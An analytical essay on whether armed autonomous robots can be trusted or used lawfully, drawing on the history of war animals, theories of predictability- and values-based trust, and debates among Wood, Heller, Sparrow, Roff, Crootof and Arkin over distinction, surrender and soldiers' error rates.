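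Winfield forecast that human-level robots were hundreds of years away, assuming that engineers would first have to understand brains. Engineers have since trained programs on enormous amounts of data to write, reason and prove theorems without most of that understanding, so abstract reasoning, at least, did not require it.

Winfield's forecast was about robots, however, and no robot yet has anything like a human's range of abilities. The hard part may remain, but there is little reason to think it will take centuries. In 2022, Zador and colleagues wrote that nobody had built an effective system that could walk to a shelf, fetch a chess set and set up the pieces. By 2026, a general-purpose model could pick and place rigid objects almost every time, and humanoids could work in kitchens. Progress might stall on tasks such as handling plugs and cloth, and nobody can say with confidence when robots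 will match people. But Winfield gave no argument that would now justify a forecast of hundreds of years.

Software matched some of the most advanced human thinking before any robot could behave convincingly like a mouse. Zador and colleagues had expected a different order. They thought that matching animals' perception and movement would be most of the work, and that the step from there to human intelligence would be considerably smaller.

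### Animal words and the single ladder

Sharkey objected to describing robots with any words taken from people or animals. People easily attribute minds to machines that move like animals. He cited a newspaper report that soldiers treated their bomb-disposal robots as comrades, sometimes risked their lives to save them, and took them fishing. In the 1990s the roboticist Mark Tilden tested a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stamping on them, losing a leg each time. An American colonel stopped the test because he found it inhumane.

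Describing a robot in human terms encourages the same mistake in people who have never encountered it. A Pentagon official praised robots because they "don't get hungry" and are "not afraid", and Sharkey replied that the same was true of a landmine and his washing machine. He called such words "linguistic Trojan horses". Someone who accepts that a robot is "humane" is likely to assume that it also has mercy and kindness, though the program may only follow a rule about limiting damage.

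His warning also applies to Winfield's comparison with an insect, although Winfield was on the same side and had commented on a draft of Sharkey's article. "As clever as an ant" suggests that the robot can do the other things an ant does, such as find its way home and keep itself alive. The comparison can also make a machine seem less capable than it is, since no ant can recognise a type of radar from its signal. Nobody can avoid these words entirely, and writing that a robot "searched" a room does no harm if the writer can also describe what the machine did. The word becomes a problem when people infer untested abilities from it.

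A single ladder from ant to human no longer works for ranking robots. On such a ladder, as in Dennett's tower, anything at a higher level can do everything the lower ones can. A robot run by GPT-6 Astra uses language and can learn from written instructions, which puts it on the top floor of Dennett's tower with people, yet it may get lost crossing a house, so neither "insect" nor "nearly human" describes it well.

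## Whether animal intelligence is a basis for trusting an armed robot

Even if engineers could rank robots by intelligence and one matched a chimpanzee, it wouldn't be clear whether anyone should arm it. In his answer on I'm a Scientist, Winfield ruled out trusting an armed robot with the intelligence of an ant, but was unsure about one with the intelligence of a chimpanzee, which he called probably the next smartest animal after humans.

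### The ant and the chimpanzee

More intelligence does not always make an animal easier to trust with a weapon. Most people would rather share a room with an armed ant than with an armed chimpanzee, although the chimpanzee is far more intelligent. The ant's problem seems to be a lack of intelligence, since it has no idea what a soldier is or what a gun does. The chimpanzee recognises individuals, uses tools and could probably learn that pulling a trigger makes somebody fall over, but these abilities do not lead most people to trust it more.

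Perhaps the threshold for trust lies above the chimpanzee, at roughly human intelligence. Winfield may have had this in mind, as he went on to say how far off human-level robots were. Or perhaps intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. A chimpanzee has aims of its own, such as getting food or frightening a rival, and the cleverer it is, the better it can use a gun to pursue them. The same is true of people, which is why no army would arm a captured enemy officer just because he was brilliant.

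Trained dogs are a good test of the threshold idea. Winfield ranks dogs as less intelligent than chimpanzees, and dogs understand no law, but armies and police forces let them bite people and would probably not give a chimpanzee the same job. People therefore trust the less intelligent animal more with the same amount of force, which is hard to explain if trust is based on intelligence.

However, the dog does not have a gun. Its handler can call it off, and the people it bites usually survive. Most people would stop trusting the same dog if it could fire a rifle, even though it would be just as intelligent. Trust in an armed animal therefore seems to depend on how consistently it follows its training and how much harm its mistakes cause. An armed robot might be more consistent than a dog, but its mistakes would do much more harm.

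### Two kinds of trust

In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Heather Roff, who studies military technology, and the philosopher David Danks asked what it would take for soldiers to trust a weapon that makes its own choices. They distinguished two kinds of trust. Predictability-based trust means relying on something because it behaves regularly in known conditions, regardless of what it understands. A soldier trusts a rifle in this way. Values-based trust means relying on an agent because one knows its aims and values and expects it to act well in new situations. Soldiers need values-based trust in each other because training can't cover everything that happens in a battle.

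In their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks called these "thin" and "thick" trust. They argued that soldiers would trust a weapon less as it became more autonomous, and would struggle to have either kind of trust in a highly autonomous one. By that they meant a machine that makes plans and adapts to changes around it, which they expected in the near future. Such a machine may do something new even in a familiar place, so a soldier can't rely on it like a rifle. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so a soldier can't easily work out its reasons as he would a comrade's.

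In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gave the example of telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. He wouldn't know in advance how it would move or whom it would classify as hostile. To trust it in a surprising situation, he would have to know what it prioritises. He added that engineers are good at making systems that work in a particular context, but not necessarily at making ones that detect when the context has changed.

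The argument is strong for a robot in a town but weak for a gun on a warship, such as the Phalanx. If a commander can keep surprises rare, the gun only needs to be predictable, and sailors can rely on it without wondering about its values.

A dog handler relies mostly on the dog's regular behaviour, but he also knows what it wants, often a toy, food or praise, and this helps him guess what it will do in a strange place. But the dog doesn't want to spare civilians, so knowing what it wants gives him no reason to expect that it will spare them.

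#### Soldiers and civilians

A soldier beside an armed robot needs to know that it won't shoot him and that it will work when he needs it. Long training with it in similar conditions might be enough to teach him that. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that American service members' trust in AI partners depended on the machines' technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight, none of which is about a machine's values. RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise describes trust in military AI in terms of what people expect the system to do, without reference to its intentions or morality, though it adds that good performance alone won't produce trust.

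If the soldier also wants the robot to treat strangers properly in situations nobody rehearsed, he would need either values-based trust or a person close enough to step in.

Civilians are much worse placed because they haven't trained with the robot or seen its test results, and often they can't leave the area. A woman facing a nervous soldier can shout that she has children with her, and she has some idea of what might calm him. Facing a robot, she wouldn't know whether to run, stand still or put down her bag. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) describes armed forces as wanting their own personnel, the public and allied countries to trust these systems. People who live where the robots would fight are not among those groups unless the war is at home.

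These civilians can't check the weapon, so they need someone else to have checked it with their safety in mind. In practice they would have to trust an army, quite possibly the enemy's. This is a good reason for regulators to discuss something other than trust. McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, found that states discuss how people can control a weapon's behaviour and hardly ever propose relying on trust in the system.

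Roff and Danks wrote in 2018 that existing military practice gave soldiers no way to develop values-based trust, and they suggested three. An army could train specialist handlers, as it does for animals. It could put the weapon through boot camp or low-stakes missions with the whole unit. Or it could change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. British military guidance of November 2024 requires qualified staff, systems that operators can understand and continuous assessment, according to *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*. These rules are sensible, but they mainly help people predict a system. It isn't obvious that any amount of training would give a soldier values-based trust in something that may not have values.

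### What armies have let animals decide

Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at UNSW Canberra, thinks animals are a far better guide to autonomous weapons than science fiction. The idea of a handler comes from the very old practice of using animals in war. In the seventh century BC, horsemen from the Greek city of Magnesia released war dogs to break up the Ephesian ranks, followed with spears and then charged. Baker's *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* collects this case and several stranger ones.

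The pigeons that the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained to steer a glide bomb during the Second World War had very little to decide. Inside the bomb, lenses projected an image of an enemy ship onto a small screen, and whenever the image slipped off centre, the pigeon pecked at controls that turned the bomb back towards the ship. People would presumably have chosen where to release the bomb, so the bird's task was close to that of the software that now guides drones to marked vehicles in Ukraine. Skinner considered the project promising, but the military dropped it, largely because electronic guidance had improved, and the pigeons were never tested in battle.

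Another American project of the same war was to attach small napalm firebombs to bats and drop them over Japanese cities, where the bats would settle in attics and eaves before a timer set off the fires. Each bat would in effect have chosen a building to burn while only looking for somewhere to roost. Some armed bats escaped at an American base and burned down a hangar and a general's car. The project ended when the atomic bomb took priority.

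Soviet anti-tank dogs had the more demanding task of running underneath enemy tanks with explosives strapped to them. A handler chose when to release each dog, which then had to find a tank. According to Fandom's *Anti tank dog*, the first 30 dogs reached the front in late summer 1941 with 40 trainers. To save fuel and ammunition, the trainers had used stationary tanks that didn't fire. At the front, dogs refused to go under moving tanks. Some ran alongside, waiting for the tanks to stop, until the Germans shot them. Gunfire frightened many others back to their own trenches, where their charges often exploded.

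Only four of the 30 dogs set off their explosives near a tank, according to War History Online's *Anti-Tank Dogs*. These are popular histories, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Crootof (2018) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* that the dogs also looked for the familiar smell of Soviet tanks on the battlefield, because the Soviets had trained them on their own diesel tanks, whereas German tanks ran on petrol.

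This is distribution shift in an animal. The dogs had learned to run under a quiet, parked tank that smelled of diesel, though the trainers believed they had taught them to attack Germans. A dog's brain is far better than a missile's software at most things, but the dogs still learned the wrong task because their training examples were badly chosen.

Today's combat assault dogs, which accompany special forces, have more freedom to choose among people. They search buildings wearing cameras, and their trainers teach them to attack anyone who is armed. Soldiers usually do any killing that follows. Baker quotes an unconfirmed newspaper report of an exception in northern Syria in 2018, when a British patrol came under fire from a building. The handler unmuzzled the dog and sent it in. The soldiers later found it standing over a dead gunman whose throat it had torn out, and trails of blood leading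 out of the back of the building.

If the story is true, the handler chose the building and the moment, and the dog chose its targets by whether they were armed. That test is much cruder than the one the law requires. It is unclear from the report who left the trails of blood. It was probably more gunmen, but the dog wouldn't have known the difference between a gunman and a frightened householder with a shotgun.

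The US Navy's dolphins and sea lions have the most independence and use the least force. They mainly find mines in shallow water and recover lost objects, and in limited circumstances they intercept divers. Once released, they decide for themselves how to do the task, but they carry no weapons. Officials have strongly denied claims that the Navy trained dolphins to attack and kill.

### The case for robots that Baker and others draw from dogs

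Baker (2021), in *The Robot Dogs of War*, compares autonomous weapons with dogs. A dog acts on its own, sometimes surprises its handler and can't answer for what it does, yet Baker knows of no published objection to using dogs as weapons, apart from concern for the dogs. He concludes from this comparison, and from a similar one with mercenaries, that some of the most common objections to autonomous weapons are overstated or misguided. His book argues that the problems of trust, control, accountability, motives and dignity don't justify a ban even when taken together. In UNSW's *Should we ban killer robots?* (2022), he predicted that these weapons would play little more than a supplementary role for some time.

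Baker compares a commander's accountability to a dog owner's. If a dog attacks someone unexpectedly, the owner has to answer for it. The dog may be put down afterwards to protect the public, not to punish the dog. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, develops this comparison with the example of looking after a neighbour's dog. The sitter is accountable for what the dog does, but the neighbour shares the blame if he never mentioned that it hates postmen. The card also compares limits on a weapon to a leash or a walled yard.

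The dog cases refute one version of the objection to robots, that nobody should ever use force through something that acts independently and can't be responsible. *When Robots Go To War* points out that military working dogs are alive and conscious but have no individual responsibilities for which anyone could punish them. Winfield said, half-jokingly, that a robot should be armed only if it is both conscious and accountable. By that standard, armies would have to stop using assault dogs.

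But the lack of objections to dogs is weak evidence that people would accept robots that do much more than dogs do. Assault dogs rarely kill, and soldiers usually follow close behind them. If an army released 5,000 dogs into a city to kill anyone the dogs took to be armed, ethicists would soon object.

Matthew Hipple, a US naval officer, argued in The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* that a war dog already meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and that people have lived with such weapons for 2,600 years and still let them guard their children. He thought machines should be less worrying than dogs because engineers determine a machine's software, fail-safes and purpose, and can mass-produce a good design. A dog, he argued, acts on instinct and imperfect training that may fail at a critical moment.

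Hipple is right that a machine won't chase a squirrel. But his claim that control over machines is "virtually total" fits a missile with a few fixed rules much better than a neural network, whose engineers don't decide exactly what it learns. Copying a network also spreads its mistakes to every machine, whereas the Soviet dogs failed in several different ways.

#### Predicting a partner without explaining it

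The philosopher Nathan Wood makes the most careful argument based on dogs. The ICRC and the Pentagon both consider it important that military AI be explainable, meaning that people can understand why it reached a result. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), Wood agrees that explanations help the engineers who design and repair a weapon, but he thinks the soldier who sends it out mainly needs to predict what it will do.

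Wood illustrates this with his own dog, Buddy. He can recognise six kinds of sniffing, each of which calls for a different response. Buddy sniffs one way in case there is food, and another way when there certainly is food and he hopes to find it before Wood does. A stranger with a written guide would do badly, because the guide might describe the urgent sniffing as faster and the stranger wouldn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might explain dogs in general far better than Wood can and still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

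In the same way, Wood argues, the handler of an assault dog can't see into its mind but knows when it may become unpredictable and, just as usefully, when it will predictably misbehave. Wood would like soldiers to be handlers of particular AI systems, ideally training with them, rather than general users who can switch between systems.

Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites a program that marked the parts of a photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky", then marked almost the same parts when prompted for evidence that the animal was a transverse flute. A soldier with a few seconds to decide might mistake such a picture for a good reason to fire. Wood also cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. He blames poor teamwork between the crew, their Aegis system and other units, and doubts that a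 more explainable system would have prevented the mistake.

Wood is persuasive about explanations, but the example of Buddy doesn't support sending out a weapon alone. Wood watches Buddy sniff and can put him on a leash. A handler can't watch or stop a drone that has lost its radio link. The handler can rely only on what they learned about it beforehand, and that learning takes time. Many attack drones fly only once. Their handlers could practise with other drones running the same software, which is an advantage over dogs, but an update could change the behaviour they had learned to expect.

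His argument also leaves out weapons that keep learning during a mission, and assumes that armies act in good faith and set cautious limits on targeting. More recently, Wood (2026) has described autonomous systems as "not properly agents" and advised against saying that they make decisions. This view is reasonable, but it makes the comparison with dogs harder to defend.

### Roff's stricter lesson from the Navy's animals

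Roff also thinks animals are the right comparison, but she draws demanding conclusions from that comparison. In Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* (2016), she described the Navy's "marine mammal system" as an animal, the trainer who also handles it on missions, and their equipment. The animal works in open water, out of sight, and adapts to what it finds while following the trainer's order. Supporters of autonomous weapons want a machine to work the same way.

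The trainer can rely on the animal because, before the mission, people train it continually and certify it, and other authorities train, certify and supervise the trainer. Roff therefore regards the animal and the person as a team in which each has its own tasks, and she has told several governments that this is what meaningful human control looks like. When the team fails, the cause may lie in any part of this arrangement and is unlikely to be the animal alone.

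Roff supports this with Florida v. Harris, a US Supreme Court case about a police dog. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that a dog's certification and continued training could show it was reliable enough for its sniff to justify a search. Roff stresses the word "continued". A dog can't keep up its own training, so somebody has to work with it constantly and record the hours.

Roff concluded that a weapon that learns and adapts would need the same treatment, because such weapons are "closer to the dolphin than they are to the landmine". An army could not approve the weapon once and then store it in a warehouse like a shell. It would have to keep training the weapon in realistic surroundings, and limit how long, how far and where it could operate. The usual legal review of new weapons would not be enough, because it assumes that the weapon will not change after the review.

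Roff's version is more useful than Baker's because an army can check whether it has met Roff's conditions. But certification that is good enough for detecting mines or drugs might be far too weak for a robot that shoots. The Navy's animals are unarmed, and a dolphin that reports a mine where there is none wastes a diver's time. A police dog that wrongly signals drugs gets somebody's car searched. Roff's essay also gives no figures for how often the Navy's animals are wrong.

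A commander may carefully weigh the expected harm to civilians before sending out an autonomous weapon, which then makes its own determination about whether to fire. Roff does warn that the weapon's determination can easily override the commander's or make it pointless. A sea lion looking for a lost object hardly raises this problem, because its trainer has made no decision about killing for it to override.

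### Crootof's objections to the analogy

Crootof agrees that animals are in many ways the best comparison, but argues that the comparison still fails. She wants to determine which law should apply to autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon is like other weapons, it is lawful as long as a commander can use it lawfully. If it is like a soldier, it must follow the law itself, which current machines can't do. The choice of comparison therefore determines whether the weapon is lawful before anyone has examined it.

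An animal combatant, meaning one that takes an active part in fighting, is not quite a weapon or a soldier. It acts independently, but nobody can teach it the laws of war or convict it of breaking them. Armies compensate for its independence by training it and for its unpredictability by limiting how they use it. This description also seems to fit robots well.

Crootof's first objection is that the comparison makes robots look too independent. A dog always keeps some will of its own, whereas a robot's owners can rewrite its software or switch it to a mode in which a person approves every shot, and an enemy who hacks it may control it completely. The risk of hacking also weakens Hipple's argument, because total control is not reassuring if an enemy has it. But Crootof's objection matters less once a robot is out of contact and hunting by itself, because its owners can't then change its software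 or switch its mode.

She also objects that an animal has one body, while an autonomous weapon need not. The US Navy's LOCUST system can launch up to thirty small drones that coordinate with each other. A larger network might combine sensors, vehicles and central software, none of which would count as an autonomous weapon on its own. A computer virus has no body. This is a serious problem for Wood's handlers too, because it is hard to see how anyone could get to know a network of 500 changing parts as well as Wood knows Buddy.

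Finally, there is almost no law on animal combatants to apply to robots. The Geneva Conventions assume that members of armed forces are human. Crootof found only one mention of animals in armed conflict in the treaties on the laws of war, a ban on attaching booby-traps to animals or their carcasses. She imagines a war dog that mistakenly carries explosives under a school bus. A medieval court might have tried the dog, since courts of the time imprisoned one dog for a year and condemned several pigs to death. Today it is unclear whether anyone would be held responsible. The legal scholar Karsten Nowrot has suggested that the handler should be, and Baker and Wood agree. That seems fair, but no treaty on war establishes it.

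As a remedy, *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, a short version of her argument in Just Security, proposes a separate treaty for "unconventional warfighters", a class that would cover robots, animals and children. She admits that the political obstacles are large. Her objections are a good reason not to settle legal questions by analogy to dogs. They weaken Roff's argument less, because an army can copy the Navy's training routine without basing any law on it.

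### Lethal force and a free choice of target

Apart from any legal question, the comparison is limited because armies have seldom let an animal both carry a lethal weapon and choose its own target. Skinner's pigeon would have steered a bomb toward a ship chosen for it, and the Navy's dolphins move freely but are unarmed. The war dogs of Magnesia chose whom to attack, but the enemy army was drawn up in front of them, so almost any choice was a good one. The Soviet dogs carried explosives and had to pick out enemy tanks by themselves, and they failed.

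An armed autonomous robot in a town would choose whom to shoot while surrounded by civilians. The animals are a reasonable basis for trusting less dangerous machines, such as a robot that searches a building and leaves the shooting to soldiers. They also show that a partner needn't be nearly human, or understand the law, to be trustworthy in a narrow job. But nobody has shown that an animal can reliably choose whom to kill when civilians are present. Robots don't panic under gunfire, so engineers may succeed where the Soviet trainers failed, but the evidence must come from tests on robots.

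## Whether fallible robots can be used lawfully, or do better than soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons would not be surprised if tests showed that robots sometimes hit the wrong people, since soldiers and other weapons do too. Some argue that a robot doesn't have to be able to judge its targets, because the law gives that duty to the people who send it. Others accept that good judgement matters but doubt that soldiers have enough of it, and expect machines to do better eventually.

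### The law addresses commanders

A bomb can't tell a soldier from a civilian, yet nobody concludes that all bombs are illegal. Nathan Wood builds on this point in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), arguing that the rule of distinction binds the people who fight, not their equipment. On his view, we should ask whether a commander can send a particular robot to a particular place without breaking the rule, rather than whether the robot itself can comply with it.

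He relies mainly on Additional Protocol I. Article 48 contains the rule of distinction, and Article 57 the duty to take precautions. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those made with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. None of these articles requires the weapon itself to recognise a civilian.

Wood tests this on an imaginary command centre in a city, with five to ten civilian cleaners and secretaries inside. He stipulates that the centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed quadcopter that recognises uniforms very well and weapons moderately well would kill the soldiers, along with three to five civilians whose mops it mistakes for rifles or whose telephone receivers it mistakes for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the quadcopter and normally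 must, since Article 57 requires the less harmful means.

One may object that the bomb kills a cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre, and that the drone is not an agent, so it cannot attack anybody and only "executes processes". If the bomb and the drone are the only options, the drone is better, and the cleaner would surely prefer it. But Wood's reply depends on treating the whole building as the target. An attacker who released the same drone over a whole district could try to call the district the target, although Article 51(5)(a) forbids bombarding a town as if the separate military objectives in it were one.

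In the example, the attacker also knows how many civilians the drone will shoot, which real armies mostly do not know. Wood accepts that his argument works only if users can make "reasonable and defensible assessments" of what a weapon is likely to do.

### A tank column in open country

Wood's argument is most convincing when the target is a column of tanks far from any town. Distinction then depends largely on recognising objects by radar, heat, sound or ground vibration. Weapons that identify tanks by sound or vibration may mistakenly attack a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Wood regards this fault as predictable. A commander can hold the weapon back if they know of a building site nearby, or use it if they know the area is empty.

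Sparrow thinks it will generally be very hard for robots to recognise surrender, but he sees tanks as a more manageable case. Tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle, and he finds it plausible that a robot could learn to recognise this. He thinks the most promising way to use autonomous weapons without attacking people who have surrendered is to limit their targets to tanks, ships, submarines and aircraft.

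The supply trucks behind the tanks would be a worse target. Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for military transport when they ran short of military ones, so a truck's shape may not show which side is using it.

### A trench

In a trench, uniforms make it fairly easy to tell soldiers from civilians, but some of the soldiers may be surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, including a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Wood infers that the soldier has to make his surrender clear, and that nobody has to guess at an intention he hasn't expressed.

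Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, agrees. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he rejects Sparrow's claim that recognising surrender fundamentally means recognising an intention. The legal test is a person's acts, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands, and Heller thinks machines can learn a short list of them.

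Wood and Heller seem right about the law. A soldier who secretly wants to give up but keeps firing is a lawful target, and one who raises his hands is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick. The robot therefore has to hold its fire until the man reaches for his gun, which doesn't require detecting a lie, and it can wait longer than a soldier could. Such tricks also work on people. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, pointed out that weaker forces have been faking protected status against human-operated weapons for centuries.

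But a robot may have trouble recognizing even an act that is easy to list, and the models that Vals AI tested often marked surrendering soldiers as targets. Sparrow adds that a robot probably can't take prisoners, so soldiers who surrender to one with no troops nearby may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Armies that expected this might start treating every surrender to a robot as fake, which he says would be disastrous.

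Wood applies the Rendulic rule to wounded soldiers, who may be unable to signal anything. Under this rule, the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. Lothar Rendulic was a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American court at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him. In Wood's example, an infantryman who can see and hear that an enemy is helpless must spare him, but a pilot strafing the same trench can't tell that he is helpless and isn't required to. The legal duty of a robot's user would likewise depend on the robot's distance and sensors.

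This could reward an army for buying robots with poor sensors. Wood tries to prevent that by insisting that a weapon's limits never excuse breaking the law and only determine where people may use it. The rule also covers information that was *reasonably* available, so a commander who could easily have sent a better camera has a weak excuse.

Wood also concedes in a footnote that autonomous weapons arguably need at least some minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight, because Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. He makes an exception where commanders use the weapons in a way that makes this unnecessary, such as a single strike that cannot be followed by another on the wounded. A robot that stays in the trench and keeps shooting needs to be able to recognise such people itself, so the competence argument largely holds for it.

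### A town where fighters wear no uniform

Article 50(1) presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Where fighters dress like everyone else, this often obliges soldiers to hold their fire until somebody does something hostile. Wood thinks a robot could follow the same policy by looking for an armed person pointing a weapon at friendly troops or protected people. Without conclusive evidence, it would spare lookouts, people directing mortar fire by telephone and people burying bombs, even though they may be lawful targets.

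This robot would be much safer than one that attacks anyone with a rifle, but less useful to an army. Sparrow notes that troops would quickly learn to stop firing when such a robot came near, which the law allows them to do. The robot would also still make serious mistakes, such as treating a shopkeeper who aims a shotgun at looters as a fighter because he is pointing a weapon at people who look like civilians.

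Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller thinks a machine would be at least as good as a soldier at telling a toy from a gun, and he cites a security system that recognises some types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. But that system monitors people passing through doorways and turnstiles. In a town with few fighters, an error rate of a few per cent can mean most of the people a robot flags are civilians. Heller concedes that a human would understand the scene better if the toys looked real and the mother didn't shout anything clear.

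### Hours after the commander's last look

A commander can follow Wood's advice only if he knows what is in the area, and he knows less the longer the robot searches. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A torpedo is on a tight leash, though it may travel for 40 minutes before it hits a ship. If the crew surrenders in that time, their deaths are a tragedy but not a war crime, because somebody checked that ship before firing. An underwater robot that hunts warships across a wide area is on a long leash, and nobody has checked the particular ship it finds.

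Sparrow gives two reasons to doubt that it is enough for the commander to take responsibility for the overall risk, even if that risk is low. First, the duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular person about to be killed, in which case an estimate made at launch doesn't fulfil it. Second, sending a weapon that can't recognise surrender may come close to ordering that there be no survivors. That depends on whether the law only forbids armies from deliberately denying the chance to surrender or also requires them to protect it.

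If launching the robot counts as attacking everything it might strike, a longer list of possible targets is more likely to include somebody who has surrendered. If each crew independently has a 1% chance of having surrendered, there is about a 40% chance that at least one crew out of 50 has.

Older law on mines supports both sides of the argument. A 1907 treaty bans free-floating contact mines that stay dangerous for more than an hour after release, and many states have banned anti-personnel landmines. But tethered naval mines and anti-tank mines remain lawful, although they can't recognise surrender either. Sparrow wrote that he was still "conflicted" about the long leash.

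The Rendulic rule makes the problem worse because it judges the commander by what he knew at launch, and he may learn nothing more while the robot is out of contact. If a family drives into the valley an hour later, nobody can call off the attack. Wood agrees that a robot without limits on time and area could present grave risks. His argument therefore supports short missions in places the commander knows well much more than it supports a robot that roams.

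Sparrow considered several ways around the surrender problem. A robot could ask a person's permission before every attack, but then it couldn't fight when the enemy jammed its radio. Troops could carry electronic surrender beacons, but insurgents probably wouldn't have them, and a soldier who lost his might be unable to surrender. John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, proposed that robots attack weapons instead of people, and imagined some that would cut up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubted that this was practical, and noted that a strike on a tank's gun may kill the crew.

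### Robots without fear or revenge

Ronald Arkin doesn't expect robots to be perfect either, but in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) he argues that they could behave better than soldiers. His simplest reason is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot because he could die if he waits, but an army can order a robot to wait and risk losing it. A robot also doesn't become angry or want revenge when a comrade dies. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin also hoped that robots working alongside soldiers would report the crimes they saw.

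He supported this with a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

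These answers are disturbing, and they support what Arkin says about anger. But the survey did not measure how often soldiers shot the wrong person, so it provides no error rate to compare with a robot's. A robot's ability to wait is also useful mainly when nobody else is in danger. If it is guarding a patrol, members of the patrol may die while it waits.

Even if robots feel no anger, leaders could still use them to kill civilians for other reasons. Arkin's own list of motives includes ethnic cleansing, punishment and strategic advantage. He called his first steps "very preliminary" and listed distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the remaining problems.

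### What is known about soldiers' mistakes

Heller accuses critics of comparing robots with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his fear. He retells the story of the toy guns with a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just seen a close friend die. In his version, the children are fifteen, there is fighting all around, and the soldier may well shoot them.

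Heller's article and one he wrote with the researcher Lena Trabucco, *Beyond the Ban*, collect much of the available evidence on human error. Some of the most striking figures are these:

| Evidence | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US armoured vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War | 27 of 35 lost to friendly fire | How often crews fired at the wrong vehicle |
| Civilian casualties in Afghanistan | Nearly half due to misidentification | How often soldiers identified people correctly |
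| Police officers in an experiment that made them anxious | Shot about one in five surrendering suspects | How soldiers behave in combat |
| Norwegian cadets after extreme lack of sleep | 59% willing to obey an order to shoot at people not positively identified as combatants | How often they receive such orders |
| Simulated combat shooting test of 2,000 US soldiers | A quarter hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets | Whether they would choose the right targets |

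The Gulf War figure shows why the last column matters. Friendly fire's share of the losses was as high as 77% partly because the Americans lost so few vehicles in other ways. If the Iraqis had destroyed 100 American vehicles, the same 27 mistakes would have caused only 21% of the losses, without the Americans being any more careful.

Other experiments have found bias in people's decisions to shoot. In one that Heller describes, American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. A robot could acquire the same bias if prejudiced people labelled its training images.

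Heller is right that critics often idealize soldiers, but he sometimes makes the same mistake with machines. The soldier he describes is exhausted and in the middle of a battle, while his evidence for machines includes the security system and a Chinese program that sorts photographs of consumer goods with about 95% accuracy. A machine feels no fear, but smoke and darkness can still block its camera's view.

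### The truck and the women with sickles

Trabucco and Heller compare people and machines more carefully by listing what an attacker would have to recognise in two scenes. In one, a civilian truck loaded with building supplies is parked where enemy forces are operating. The attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck rather than a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries supplies for civilian building rather than ammunition.

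In the other scene, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker has to recognise that the women are wearing civilian clothes with no military sign, that they are cutting grass and not digging defensive positions, and that their tools are not rifles.

This second scene took place in Afghanistan. American soldiers thought the women were men, because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass, and mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen. Trabucco and Heller argue that a machine would not have assumed the women were hostile just because it expected to find enemies, or seen guns because it was holding one. They cite an experiment which found that people holding guns tend to see guns in other people's hands.

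A robot that had a good camera and waited before attacking might well have recognised the sickles. The truck is a harder case, because a camera can show planks but not whether somebody will use them for a school or a bunker, which a human attacker would often not know either.

Trabucco and Heller wrote that systematic comparison of soldiers and machines was "entirely non-existent", and they don't claim to have shown that machines would do better. They proposed a research programme that would identify the mental tasks each legal rule requires and measure how well soldiers and machines perform them. Researchers would then estimate how much soldiers and machines could each improve, and map the situations in which one does better than the other.

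### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair test would give soldiers and robots the same scenes, the same time to decide and the same rules for holding fire. It would include tired soldiers and robots with dirty lenses. It would also need a realistic mix of civilians and fighters, because a robot tested mostly on fighters could perform far better in the test than it would in a town. Researchers would have to count the fighters that soldiers and robots missed as well as the civilians they shot, because a robot could avoid shooting civilians by never firing. They would also have to look for rare faults that could make many robots fail together.

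Even after such a test, people could disagree about the pass mark. Sparrow describes three possible standards for recognising surrender. A robot might have to do as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. If soldiers, like the anxious police officers, shot one in five of those surrendering, a robot that shot one in six would meet the lowest standard.

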